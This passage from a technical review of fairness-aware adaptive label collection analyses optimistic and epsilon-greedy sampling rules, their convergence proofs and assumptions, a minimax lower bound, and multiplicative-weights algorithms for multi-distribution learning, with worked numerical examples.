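On Adult, the adaptive schemes kept collecting labels mainly for white men after accuracy on that group had almost stopped rising, though more labels could still have helped other groups. A wider margin would not have solved this, because the learner had correctly identified the group with the highest error. The algorithm's guarantee also assumes that the best classifier for any one group does worse on every other group. Abernethy and colleagues object that this condition often fails in practice, as it does when one group is much harder to classify than the rest.

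Shekhar and colleagues propose adding a trend term to the bound, so that a group whose accuracy is rising gets a higher bound than one whose accuracy has levelled off. They use the Mann–Kendall statistic, S. To calculate it, take every pair of measurements in a group's accuracy record, add 1 if the later one is higher and subtract 1 if it is lower. The full bound is then

average loss + c₀/√N_g + c₁ × S/(standard deviation of S).

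For example, suppose a group's accuracy has been 70%, 72%, 71%, 74% and 75%. Nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so S = 9 − 1 = 8. With five measurements and no trend, the usual formula gives S a standard deviation of about 4.1, so the ratio is about 2. With c₁ = 0.1, the group's bound rises by about 0.2, enough to offset a 20-point difference in loss. If a group's accuracy has no trend, its adjustment averages zero.

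They tested the term on two artificial groups, using logistic regression. In the hard group, u, the points for each label are spread evenly along a segment of the same line, and the two segments overlap. For instance, if one segment runs from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.4 to 1.4, any boundary that crosses the overlap misclassifies 30% of the group. A few examples are enough to find such a boundary, and further examples from u cannot reduce the error. In the other group, v, most points lie in easily separated clusters, but some lie in sparse, overlapping clusters, where the learner needs many examples to place the boundary well.

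Over 100 trials, the greedy rule, the optimistic algorithm, and the optimistic algorithm with the trend term all had similar accuracy on u, the worst-off group. The version with the trend term had an average accuracy on v 4 points higher than the other two. The trend term used c₁ = 0.1 and each group's last 20 draws.

This shows that the trend term can work in a case designed for it. Every boundary that crosses the overlap is equally good for u, so the learner could adjust the boundary to suit v without raising u's error. When the groups' best boundaries differ, as in the two-Gaussian example, moving labels away from the worst-off group can raise its error. Shekhar and colleagues' results on real data all come from the version without the trend term.

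The term can also lower a group's bound when that group needs more labels. If new labels from group A move the boundary away from group B, B's accuracy falls, S becomes negative, and B's bound drops. Noise also shifts a group's bound, typically by about 10 points when c₁ = 0.1, because the ratio has a standard deviation of 1 even with no trend and independent measurements.

A learner can mistake slow improvement for none. Suppose a group's error is 30% plus 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Increasing N from 4,000 to 4,500 lowers the error by 0.09 percentage points, which the learner could not detect because the standard error on 4,000 comparison examples is about 0.7 points. Increasing N from 4,000 to 8,000 would lower the error by nearly half a point, which might be worth the cost of the extra labels.

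The Mann–Kendall statistic also ignores the size of each change, so a group that gains 0.1 points at every step has the same S as one that gains 3. Cai and colleagues account for size in their polygenic-risk simulation. The learner collected 100 samples at a time and fitted a straight line to each group's last five performance measurements, using the slope to estimate the gain per sample. Using more measurements would reduce the noise but include older, steeper parts of the learning curve. To allow for noise, the learner drew a random slope for each group from a range around the estimate, excluding negative values, and used these slopes to choose which group to sample next. A group with an uncertain slope could therefore still be chosen, and the learner never treated a fall in measured performance as evidence that more data would do harm.

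Their method maximises a weighted sum of the groups' performance, so it does not by itself protect the worst-off group. A learner with the risk target could use the slope only to test for stalling. It would buy labels from the worst-off group while the estimated gain is worth the price, then move to the next worst. This follows the priority order of lexicographic minimax fairness, but nobody has proved a guarantee for it.

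### Later comparisons

The results on the five datasets date from 2021, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Later comparisons mostly test simpler rules. Cai and colleagues tested greedy sampling. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) compares five ways of collecting labels when the labels are biased, including the epsilon-greedy rule but not the optimistic algorithm.

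The closest later work is *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, by Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024). Their learner chooses among collection sites, such as hospitals, without knowing in advance exactly who will take part at each. In each round it trains a classifier, finds the group for which the classifier is worst at ranking positive cases above negative ones, and samples from the site where it expects the largest share of that group. The rule adds no margin for uncertainty. They report that sampling designed for fairness often over-samples majority groups, which fits the Adult result, where the worst-off group was also the largest.

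Borza and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to the optimistic algorithm. The algorithm chooses its mixture for one prediction task and one class of classifiers, but people reuse datasets for many tasks and models. A mixture that is fair for a logistic regression predicting income may be unfair for a neural network, or for a logistic regression predicting something else.

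## Why the excess risk shrinks: the finite-sample guarantee

Shekhar and colleagues prove that under their optimistic algorithm the excess risk falls towards zero at a rate of roughly 1/√n, and that no sampling rule can beat that rate in general. The upper bound applies to the mixture of labels the learner collects, so it needs an extra term to cover the classifier the learner trains. The bound also relies on assumptions that are more plausible for two groups than for many.

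### The mixture and the trained classifier

Let p be the final mixture of the training set, and let f* be the best classifier for the fair mixture. The theorem bounds

max_g L_g(f_p) − max_g L_g(f*),

where max_g means the highest value over the k groups. The learner never has f_p, which would take unlimited data. Suppose a learner in the two-Gaussian example collects ten training examples, two from u and eight from v. Since u's fair share is 0.2, the quantity in the theorem is zero. A line fitted to ten points could still be far from the best one.

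To cover the trained classifier, f̂, add the mixture margin from the optimistic algorithm. Training gives f̂ an average loss no higher than that of f_p, and either classifier's average loss is within

ρ = p₁e(N₁) + … + p_k e(N_k)

of its true average risk over the mixture. On each group, the margin therefore gives

L_g(f̂) ≤ L_g(f_p) + 2Cρ/p_g.

The worst-group excess risk of the trained classifier is then at most the theorem's bound plus 2Cρ divided by the smallest share in p. Ignoring logarithms, ρ is at most of order √(kd/n), so the extra term shrinks at the same rate as the bound. The gradient method of Abernethy and colleagues doesn't need this step because its guarantee covers the averaged model that the learner keeps.

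### Four assumptions

In the table, p and q are any two mixtures, and f_g is the best classifier for group g alone.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | L_g(f_p) is continuous in p, and p_g > q_g implies L_g(f_p) < L_g(f_q) | A larger share of the data always lowers a group's risk |
| Own-group advantage | L_g(f_g) < L_j(f_g) for every other group j | The best classifier for one group has a higher risk on every other group |
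| Stability | If f's average risk over p is within a small h of f_p's, then L_g(f) is within Ch/p_g of L_g(f_p) | Classifiers with nearly the same average risk have similar risks on each group |
| Uniform deviation | With probability at least 1 − δ/2, average losses on N examples are within e(N) of the true risks, and e(N) shrinks to zero | Large samples give accurate estimates for every classifier at once |

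The stability condition follows an earlier version of the paper, where C is twice the C in the published version. With this C, the factor of 2C in the mixture margin is correct.

Uniform deviation is the mildest of the four assumptions, because any class with finite VC dimension satisfies it. The bound holds simultaneously for every group, classifier and sample size, so it remains valid when the learner uses earlier results to choose the next group.

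With two groups, monotonicity is almost automatic, because raising a group's share can't raise that group's risk if risk is defined by the training loss. The assumption also requires the risk to fall strictly and without jumps. In the credit example, however, the cut-off does jump when training minimises the number of mistakes.

With three or more groups, monotonicity is a much stronger condition than it looks because, together with continuity, it makes each group's risk depend only on its own share. Suppose two mixtures give group A the same share. If we increase A's share slightly in the first mixture, A's risk there must be lower than in the second. As the increase shrinks to zero, continuity implies that A's risk in the original first mixture is at most its risk in the second. The same argument works with the mixtures swapped, so the two risks are equal. This rules out most real problems,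 where replacing labels from B with labels from C can change A's risk.

### How a unique fair mixture equalises the risks

Shekhar and colleagues use monotonicity and own-group advantage to derive a single fair mixture at which all groups have the same risk, M*. The argument for groups u and v has four steps.

1. The worst-group risk of f_p changes continuously with p, and u's share lies between 0 and 1 inclusive, so some mixture attains the minimum.
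2. That mixture includes both groups. If it consisted entirely of u, its best classifier would be f_u, which has a higher risk on v than on u. Moving a small share to v would lower v's risk and leave u's risk below v's old one, so the worst-group risk would fall.
3. The two risks are equal. If v's were higher, the learner could again move a small share from u to v and lower the worst-group risk.
4. No other mixture does as well. Any other mixture gives one of the groups a smaller share, so that group's risk is above M*.

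In the two-Gaussian example, M* is 10.3%.

For more groups, the proof moves share from the group with the lowest risk to the group with the highest. It relies heavily on the strong form of monotonicity, as a small change to the credit example shows. If we add a group C whose members repay when they score above 0.5, with scores spread evenly as before, a cut-off of 0.5 misjudges 10% of A, 10% of B and nobody in C. This cut-off gives the lowest possible worst-group risk, but no cut-off makes all three risks equal. Own-group advantage holds, because each group's own cut-off misjudges none of its members and at least 10% of every other group. Monotonicity fails, because C's error depends on the balance between A and B. A group that sits between two others in this way may be classified accurately without any labels of its own.

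### When one group is harder than the rest

Own-group advantage is the condition that Abernethy and colleagues say often fails in practice. Suppose that for the earlier groups A and B, where no classifier gets below 5% error on A or 30% on B, B's best classifier misclassifies 12% of A. Own-group advantage requires that classifier to do worse on A than on B, but it does better. No mixture can then equalize the two risks, because B's is always at least 30% and A's is at most 12%.

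The fair mixture then consists entirely of B. The theorem's bound divides by the smallest fair share, which is now zero, so it gives no guarantee. The algorithm may still work well, since sending nearly every request to B suits the risk target, but we can no longer use the proof to explain why. The Adult census data look like such a case.

Abernethy and colleagues also write that the algorithm has no guaranteed rate of convergence. Shekhar and colleagues state a rate, but the objection has some merit because the rate doesn't follow unless one of their assumptions is corrected.

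### A conflict between stability and monotonicity

Stability and monotonicity contradict each other, as the two-Gaussian example shows when training minimises the number of mistakes. With 20% of the data from u, the best line misclassifies 10.3% of each group. With 25% from u, it misclassifies 8.5% of u and 10.8% of v. On the first mixture, the second line's average risk is only 0.056 percentage points higher than the first's, because u's gain nearly cancels v's loss. But v's risk is about half a point higher, so C must be at least 7.5. If u's share rises only to 21%, C must be at least 33.

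The required C grows without bound as the mixtures get closer. When the learner switches from one mixture's best classifier to another's, the average risk over the first mixture rises by at most the total difference in shares times the largest change in any group's risk. As the difference in shares shrinks to zero, so does the ratio of the rise in average risk to that largest change.

The repair is simple. The proof applies stability only to the classifiers that the learner actually trains, so it is enough to assume, with high probability, that

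L_g(f̂) is within 2Cρ/p_g of L_g(f_p)

in every round that the proof uses. This does not conflict with monotonicity. When the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, training on N examples typically misplaces the boundary by an amount of order 1/√N, which changes each group's risk by a similar order, and ρ shrinks no faster than that. The rest of the proof uses this weaker assumption. Nothing comparable rescues monotonicity when there are many groups, so the result is most secure for two.

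### The last request to an over-sampled group

If the final mixture is exactly fair, the excess risk is zero. Otherwise, at least one group has more than its fair share, since the shares add up to 1. The proof uses the last round in which the learner requested an example from any such group. Let a be the group chosen in that round. In this part of the proof, n is the number of rounds, each of which adds one training example.

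After that round, the learner never requests from a again, so a's share can only fall. It ends above the fair share p*_a, so it must have been above p*_a when the learner made the request. By then a had at least p_min × n training examples, where p_min is the smallest fair share. For large n this is more than the forced-exploration minimum of n^ξ. With p_min = 0.2 and ξ = 0.5, this holds after 25 rounds. The learner must therefore have chosen a for having the highest upper confidence bound.

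Write U_g for group g's upper confidence bound in that round, and let p, ρ and N_a take their values at the time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation bounds hold for both the training and the comparison examples. Then for every other group g,

L_g(f_p) ≤ U_g ≤ U_a ≤ L_a(f_p) + 2e(N_a) + 4Cρ/p_a < M* + 2e(N_a) + 4Cρ/p*_a.

The links in this chain hold for the following reasons, from left to right.

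1. The margins in U_g cover both the error in the comparison estimate and the gap between f̂ and f_p, so U_g is at least the true risk.
2. The learner picked a, so no group's bound was higher than a's.
3. U_a can exceed the true risk by at most twice its margins, once for the estimation errors and once for the margins themselves.
4. Group a had more than its fair share, so by monotonicity its risk was below M*. Replacing p_a with the smaller p*_a can only enlarge the last term.

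Let B₀ be the sum of the two terms after M*. At that moment, the mixture's best classifier had a risk of at most M* + B₀ on every group. The second link depends on the optimistic rule, because a group with a much higher risk than group a would have had a higher bound, and the learner would have requested a label from that group instead.

### Why the proof needs several phases

The proof must still account for the labels collected after the last request to a. These all come from other groups, and because the groups share a classifier, they can move its boundary away from one that suits a. They can also change the balance among the other groups. The bound M* + B₀ applies to the mixture at the time of the last request to a, which differs from the final mixture. A standard bandit problem would not need this extra step, because the learner estimates unrelated averages and an error bound that holds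 at one point continues to hold.

Shekhar and colleagues therefore repeat the argument in phases. They illustrate this with a made-up run of 20 requests to four groups, each with a fair share of 25%.

| After request | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 69.2% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| 19 | 47.4% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 45% | 20% | 20% | 15% |

Only group 1 ends above its fair share, and its last request, number 13, ends the opening phase. The other three groups receive all the later requests, so their combined share rises and at least one of them must gain share after request 13. Groups 2 and 3 both do, and the last request to either is number 19, which goes to group 3.

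The same chain applies at request 19, with group 3 in place of a. At request 13, group 3's risk was at most M* + B₀. Its share has grown since then, so by monotonicity its risk is now lower. Every group's risk is now at most M* + B₀ + B₁, where B₁ is the corresponding pair of terms for group 3. Group 4 receives the final request, which adds one more such term.

Each phase permanently removes at least one group from those receiving requests, so there are at most k phases. With two groups, the learner makes its last request to the over-sampled group, then requests labels only from the other group until the budget runs out.

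The remaining step is to show that the terms B₀, B₁ and so on are small. Forced exploration guarantees every group at least (p_min × n)^ξ examples by the end of the opening phase, so B₀ shrinks to zero, though slowly, as n grows. The worst-group risk then approaches M*. Only the fair mixture attains M*, so the collected mixture must approach the fair mixture. Once every group's share is close to its fair share, each group has about p_min × n examples or more, and each term is at most of order (C/p_min) × e(p_min × n).

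This last step works only when the budget is large enough. In the two-Gaussian example, raising u's share from 0.20 to 0.25 raises the worst-group risk by only half a percentage point, so the slow bound from forced exploration can rule out such a mixture only once it falls below half a point. With C = 1, ξ = 0.5 and the most generous settings the proof allows, that takes more than 10²¹ rounds. A learner also couldn't check whether its budget is large enough, because that depends on how the unknown risks change near the unknown fair mixture.

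### The rate, and what it gives in practice

Adding up the phases gives an excess risk of at most order

(kC/p_min) × e(p_min × n),

which for a class of VC dimension d, ignoring logarithms, is

kC√d / (p_min^1.5 × √n).

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound. The bound is more sensitive to the other factors. Cutting the smallest fair share, p_min, from 0.2 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by 8, and bringing it back down takes 64 times as many labels. If all k groups have equal fair shares, p_min is 1/k and the bound grows like k^2.5. Going from 2 groups to 10 then multiplies the bound by 56, and keeping the bound unchanged takes 3,125 times as many labels.

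The next table applies the formula to the two-Gaussian example, with d = 3, k = 2, δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.2. It sets C and the hidden constant to 1, which is generous because the proof's constants are larger. N is the number of training examples from the easier group, u. The total is twice the size of the training set, to allow for the comparison set.

| N | Total labels | e(N) | Bound on excess risk |
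|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.207 | 2.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 30,000,000 | 300 million | 0.005 | 0.05 |

With 100,000 labels, the bound is more than twice the highest possible error rate. With 10 million, it guarantees only a worst-group risk of at most 35%, although 10.3% is achievable. But in Shekhar and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm's mixture came close to the fair one with a budget of 1,000 labels.

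So the theorem is useful for comparing sampling rules, but not for choosing a budget or certifying a classifier. If the assumptions hold, a rule that adds a margin and keeps some forced exploration can't stay stuck at a bad mixture forever, whereas the plain greedy rule can. The theorem also shows that a guarantee is hardest to get when there are many groups, when the fair share is very small, or when classifiers perform similarly on average but differ greatly on individual groups.

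### The bound for the epsilon-greedy rule

For the plain greedy rule, Abernethy and colleagues had proved a weaker result in 2020. It covers two groups and a learner that measures losses on the training set itself. With high probability, after T rounds, either the two groups' risks differ by at most

2√( d ln(2T/δ) / N ),

where N is the number of examples from the group with fewer, or the next request goes to the group with the higher true risk. Nothing in the result forces N to grow. For a group stuck at four examples after 200 rounds, with d = 3 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 5.2, which permits any difference in error rates.

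Random exploration supplies the missing growth. Shekhar and colleagues extend their phased proof to the epsilon-greedy rule when γ is positive and below k × p_min. Let q = γ/k, the share of the training data that random picks alone supply to each group. The excess risk is then at most of order

(kC/q) × e(N_q), where N_q is slightly less than q(p_min − q)n.

The expression for N_q comes from considering the last greedy request to an over-sampled group. Random picks account for only about qn of that group's examples, so at least (p_min − q)n came from greedy requests, and at least that many rounds must have passed by the last one. By then, random picks have given every group an average of about q examples per round. If q reached p_min, an over-sampled group's whole surplus might come from random picks, and there would be no greedy request to consider.

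The epsilon-greedy bound is always looser than the one for the optimistic algorithm. In the two-Gaussian example with γ = 0.1, q is 0.05 and N_q is about 0.0075n, compared with 0.2n for the optimistic algorithm. Ignoring logarithms and the different hidden constants, the epsilon-greedy bound is about 21 times as large. It is smallest at γ = 0.3, where it is still about 7 times as large. A learner would need to know p_min to choose that value in advance.

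These ratios compare two upper bounds, both of which may be loose. In the experiments, the two rules showed no such gap when both were well tuned.

### Why no rule can beat 1/√n

To show that the rate can't be improved in general, Shekhar and colleagues construct two problems that are hard to tell apart but need different mixtures. Both are versions of the two-Gaussian model, with straight boundaries and a loss that counts mistakes.

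In version 1, group u's means are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), while v's are at (−1−s, −1−s) and (1+s, 1+s) for some small s. The means of u are slightly closer together, so u is the harder group. Version 2 swaps the distances, which makes v harder. (The original proof allows any starting distance. Setting it to 1 keeps the numbers simple.)

**Excess risk from the wrong mixture.** In version 1, the fair mixture gives u more than half the data. With equal shares, the best line is almost exactly the vertical axis, which lies 1 standard deviation from u's means and misclassifies 15.9% of u. The fair line lies about 1 + s/2 standard deviations from all four means. Equal shares therefore raise u's risk by about 0.12s, and the increase is larger if u has less than half the data. In version 2, giving u more than half raises v's risk just as much.

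The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much an example helps, on average, to distinguish two distributions. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, it is half the squared distance between their means. Switching versions moves each mean by s in both coordinates, so the squared distance is 2s² and the divergence is s² per example. This is the same for both groups and both labels, so the total divergence from n requests is ns², however the learner divides them. Shekhar and colleagues give the total as ns²/2, which is half the correct value.

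**Limit on telling the versions apart.** By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most the square root of half their divergence. Here that bound is s√(n/2). Shekhar and colleagues use this expression in the rest of their proof, and it matches the corrected divergence, so the slip doesn't affect their conclusion.

**Choice of s.** Set s = 1/√(2n), which makes the limit exactly one half. Consider the event that u ends up with more than half the data. If a rule avoids this mistake in version 2 with high probability, it must often give u too little in version 1. The probabilities of choosing the wrong side in the two versions add up to at least one half, so in at least one version the probability is a quarter or more. The expected excess risk there is at least about

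¼ × 0.12 × 1/√(2n) ≈ 0.021/√n.

The less precise constant in the original proof gives 0.009/√n. With either constant, no sampling rule can guarantee an excess risk that shrinks faster than 1/√n on every problem of this kind. The optimistic algorithm's upper bound shrinks at that rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The upper and lower bounds shrink at the same rate, but their values are far apart. With 10,000 labels, the lower bound is about 0.02 percentage points. The upper bound for the same pair of problems, again with C and the hidden constant set to 1, is about 150 percentage points.

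The 1/√n rate comes from the difficulty of identifying the worse-off group. In an idealised version of the credit example, Abernethy and colleagues suppose the learner trains on exact risks and always knows which group is worse off. With evenly spread scores and a particular convex loss, the cut-off then approaches the fair one at a rate of 1/n. Quadrupling the number of rounds cuts the remaining distance by three quarters, whereas the guarantee for the noisy problem shrinks by only half.

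### What the lower bound leaves open

The mirrored problems have two groups, fair shares close to one half and straight-line boundaries, so the lower bound does not show whether the excess risk must grow with k, with C or as the smallest fair share falls. The upper bound's factor of k/p_min^1.5 could reflect a real difficulty in the problem or a loose proof.

Related results suggest that the proof overstates how quickly the number of labels needed grows with the number of groups. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, give a lower bound of order (d + k ln k)/ε² on the labels needed to learn one predictor for k distributions. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) shows that this many labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, going from 2 groups to 10 raises the lower bound by about 21%, while the optimistic algorithm's bound implies a factor of 3,125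 when the fair shares are equal. These results concern the learner's final predictor, which may combine several classifiers, so they do not directly establish how fast a mixture can approach the fair one.

There is less evidence about the smallest fair share. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to constants for linear regression with two groups. The bias term of the error is smallest when otherwise comparable groups supply equal numbers of examples. This term grows as the groups become more different, which strengthens the case for keeping their numbers close. So at least one problem with matching bounds has a penalty for very unequal samples, but this does not establish the power of 1.5 in the classification bound.

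## Treating the allocation as a game against an adversary

The guarantee for the optimistic algorithm assumes that some mixture gives every group the same risk, and it weakens quickly as the number of groups grows. Another line of research, which describes the learner's task as a game between two players, does not need this assumption and works much better with many groups.

One player, the learner, chooses a classifier f. The other, the adversary, chooses a weight for each group, w₁ to w_k, with the weights adding up to 1. The learner then pays the adversary the weighted risk,

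w₁L₁(f) + … + w_kL_k(f).

The adversary is the part of the algorithm that moves weight towards groups with high losses. When the classifier is known, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest risk, so the learner's loss is the worst-group risk. A learner who must commit to one classifier should therefore choose the one with the lowest worst-group risk. OPT denotes that lowest risk.

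A learner can sometimes lower its worst-group expected risk by randomising. In Agarwal and Zhang's example with three classifiers, the risks on groups 1 and 2 were (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4), so OPT is 0.51. Using the first classifier for a random 9.9% of people and the third for everyone else gives both groups an expected risk of 0.46. The adversary cannot raise this risk, and it can stop the learner from lowering it by giving group 1 a weight of 0.54 and group 2 a weight of 0.46. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium like this exists in every finite zero-sum game where both players can randomise.

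### Multiplicative weights

The risks are unknown, so the learner cannot calculate an equilibrium directly. It can approach one by playing many rounds, with the adversary adjusting its group weights after each. The usual adjustment, called multiplicative weights or Hedge, multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Abernethy and colleagues' accelerated method updates its weights similarly.

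The table shows two updates for three groups with η = 1. After the first update, the learner trains a new classifier, which has a lower loss on group 3 and higher losses on the other two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Loss of first classifier | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Multiplier | 1.105 | 1.221 | 1.492 |
| New weight | 0.289 | 0.320 | 0.391 |
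| Loss of second classifier | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Multiplier | 1.150 | 1.246 | 1.377 |
| New weight | 0.262 | 0.314 | 0.424 |

The greedy rule would have moved all the weight to group 3 after the first classifier. Multiplicative weights moves it gradually, and real runs use a much smaller η, so one misleading measurement has little effect.

### Why good play protects the worst-off group

Suppose that in each of T rounds the learner trains a classifier whose weighted risk is within ε₁ of the lowest possible for the current weights. The proof of the guarantee then has four steps.

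1. The classifier with the lowest worst-group risk has a weighted risk of at most OPT, whatever the weights. The learner's classifier in each round therefore has a weighted risk of at most OPT + ε₁.
2. With a suitable η and losses between 0 and 1, the adversary's average income is at most 2√(ln(k)/T) below what it would have earned by keeping all its weight on any single group. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, gives this standard bound.
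3. Together, these facts mean that the T classifiers' average risk on every group is at most OPT + ε₁ + 2√(ln(k)/T).
4. If the learner picks one of the T classifiers at random for each prediction, its expected risk on a group equals that average.

With 20 groups, the last term falls to 0.05 after about 4,800 rounds.

No step of the argument requires the groups' risks to be equal. In the earlier example, where no mixture can equalise the risks of groups A and B, the adversary moves nearly all its weight to B and the guarantee still holds. The argument also does not use the stability constant C or the smallest fair share, both of which enlarge the optimistic algorithm's bound.

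### An algorithm for a finite class

Training to within ε₁ takes labels, and the adversary needs labels too, to estimate each group's loss. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, reduce the total by letting both players use multiplicative weights. The learner keeps a weight for every classifier, so the class must be finite. All weights start equal, and the algorithm then works in blocks of k steps:

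1. At the start of a block, buy one example from each group and store it.
2. At each step, pick a group at random according to the current group weights and buy one example from it. Lower each classifier's weight according to its loss on that example.
3. In the same step, calculate the average loss of the weighted classifiers on each group's stored example, and raise the group weights accordingly.
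4. After k steps, start a new block with new stored examples.

At the end, the learner averages the classifier weights over all steps and uses them as probabilities for choosing a classifier.

The two players need different amounts of data. One example from the current mixture tests every classifier at once, which is all the learner needs. The adversary has to compare groups, which takes an example from each. Using the stored examples for k steps spreads that cost, so each step takes two labels on average. The total is of order

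(ln M + k ln(k/δ)) / ε²,

where M is the number of classifiers and δ is the chance of failure. Sampling each group separately would multiply ln M by k.

The published proof has a gap because it assumes that the stored examples give unbiased estimates of the groups' losses throughout the block. After the first step, those examples have influenced the group weights, and therefore which examples the learner receives. The paper's revision history lists a correction to a minor mistake in the relevant lemma. A simple way to avoid the problem is to draw one new example at each step from a group chosen uniformly at random, multiply its loss by k, and count the other groups' losses as zero. These estimates are noisier but correct on average, and the total has the same order of growth.

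The result also corrects an earlier claim by Chen, Zhang and Zhou that learning for k groups sometimes requires about ln(k) times as many labelled examples as learning for one. Haghtalab and colleagues found a small error in the proof, which Chen and colleagues confirmed. The extra groups add about k ln(k)/ε² examples to the number needed for one group, instead of multiplying that number by ln(k).

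### A test on neural networks

Haghtalab and colleagues also adapted their method to neural networks trained on existing data. The standard method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), draws equally from all groups and multiplies each example's loss by its group's weight. Their method draws more examples from groups with high weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities and pairs of sentences.

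| Dataset and training | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | **86.4%** |
| Birds, stopped early | 6.7% | 85.8% | **87.1%** |
| Celebrities, standard | 41.1% | 41.7% | **88.9%** |
| Celebrities, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% | **90.6%** |
| Sentences, standard | 66.3% | 66.6% | **70.3%** |
| Sentences, stopped early | 66.0% | **77.7%** | 43.1% |

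Weighted sampling usually performed best, by a wide margin on the celebrity photographs under standard training. It did far worse than either alternative on sentences with early stopping. The experiments show that drawing examples by weight can train a better network than multiplying their losses by the weights. Because they resampled a fixed dataset, they do not measure how many fewer labels a learner would need.

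### Reusing labels as the weights change

There are infinitely many straight-line boundaries, so the learner cannot keep a weight for each one. It can instead retrain in every round on the current mixture. If it labels a new training set each time, it needs about (d + k)/ε² labels per round for about 1/ε² rounds. The total, about (d + k)/ε⁴, is often more than it would need to sample each group separately.

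*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* avoids this by keeping every training label and changing only how much it counts. Let N be a number of order (d + k)/ε². Each round has four steps:

1. Compare each group's current weight with the record made at the last purchase. If any weight has at least doubled, update the record to each group's highest weight so far, and buy enough labels to bring each group's stock to N times its recorded weight.
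2. Train a classifier on the whole stock, multiplying each example's loss by its group's current weight divided by the number of examples in that group's stock.
3. Buy a few new examples from every group and measure the classifier's loss on them.
4. Update the group weights by multiplicative weights.

A group's training weight is therefore separate from its number of labels. The weight can rise or fall in every round, while the number of labels only grows. The next table tracks three groups with N = 10,000.

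| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Labels in stock | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Weight some rounds later | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Labels in stock | 3,333 | 3,333 | 7,000 |
| Weight later still | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Labels in stock | 3,333 | 3,333 | 7,000 |

The second set of weights triggers a purchase because group 3's weight has more than doubled. The third does not, because group 1's weight has risen only from 0.33 to 0.50. In that last round, group 3 supplies 51% of the labels but has 20% of the weight, and each example from group 1 counts about five times as much as one from group 3. Under the earlier sampling rules, a group's share of the labels determined how much it counted in training. Here the learner can correct an overshoot in the weights without buying more labels.

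Reuse is safe if every group has enough labels for its weight. With losses between −1 and 1, the variance of the weighted average loss is at most

w₁²/n₁ + … + w_k²/n_k,

which is no larger than 1 divided by the smallest ratio n_g/w_g. In the last round of the example, the smallest ratio is group 1's, 3,333/0.50 = 6,667. The doubling rule keeps every ratio above N/2. The proof also has to cover every classifier and every possible set of weights, because the same labels helped to determine both. Covering the classifiers contributes d to the size of N, and covering the weights contributes k.

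The hardest part of the proof shows that the groups cannot each in turn receive nearly all the weight, which would raise the stock to k times N. The learner retrains against the current weights in every round, so a group's loss cannot stay far above the average for long, and its weight takes about 1/ε² rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight groups can have weights of 1/8 or more at any time, and the run lasts about ln(k)/ε² rounds, so only a modest number of groups can ever reach 1/4. A longer argument covers smaller weights and shows that the groups' highest weights add up to no more than a logarithmic factor, so the total number of labels is about (d + k)/ε².

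The weights change many times, but the learner does not need to collect new labels after each change. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives an algorithm that uses a near-optimal total number of labels, collected in about √k rounds.

### The label counts compared

Take d = 50, k = 20 and ε = 0.05. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the published bounds give these totals.

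| Approach | Order of growth | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sample each group separately | dk/ε² | 400,000 |
| Retrain on new labels every round | (d + k)/ε⁴ | 11,200,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 8,008,000 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, extended to VC classes | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 48,000 |
| *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* | (d + k)/ε² | **28,000** |

The best adaptive method needs one fourteenth as many labels as separate sampling. The reduction is a factor of dk/(d + k), which is always smaller than both d and k. With k = 2 groups and d = 50, the factor is only 1.9.

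These figures describe growth rates and can't be used to set an actual budget. With its printed constants and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* would need at least 15 trillion labels for this problem, while the uniform deviation bound used earlier requires about 190 million under separate sampling. A learner would have to run the algorithm with much smaller constants, which loses the guarantee, and check the result on a comparison set.

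Peng independently reached nearly the same total by reducing the number of rounds. The adversary can fall short by up to 2√(ln(k)/T) when losses range from 0 to 1. If the groups' losses in each round lie within a range of width B, this bound is multiplied by B, so halving the range cuts the number of rounds needed for the same bound to a quarter.

To narrow the range, each round runs a coarser version of the same algorithm, which finds a classifier with a worst-group risk within √ε of OPT. The learner also rounds very low losses up to OPT − √ε, after using a test to remove the classifiers for which this rounding would distort the average. The coarse run uses about (d + k)/ε² labels, no more than a round already used, and the number of rounds falls from about 1/ε² to 1/ε.

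The total is then (d + k)/ε³, or 560,000 labels in the example. Using this improved algorithm for the coarse runs lowers the exponent to 8/3 and the total to about 206,000. Repeating this substitution brings the exponent as close to 2 as desired. But the test takes exponential computing time because it examines classifiers one by one, whereas the method that reuses labels needs only an ordinary training procedure.

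### The drawback of a random classifier

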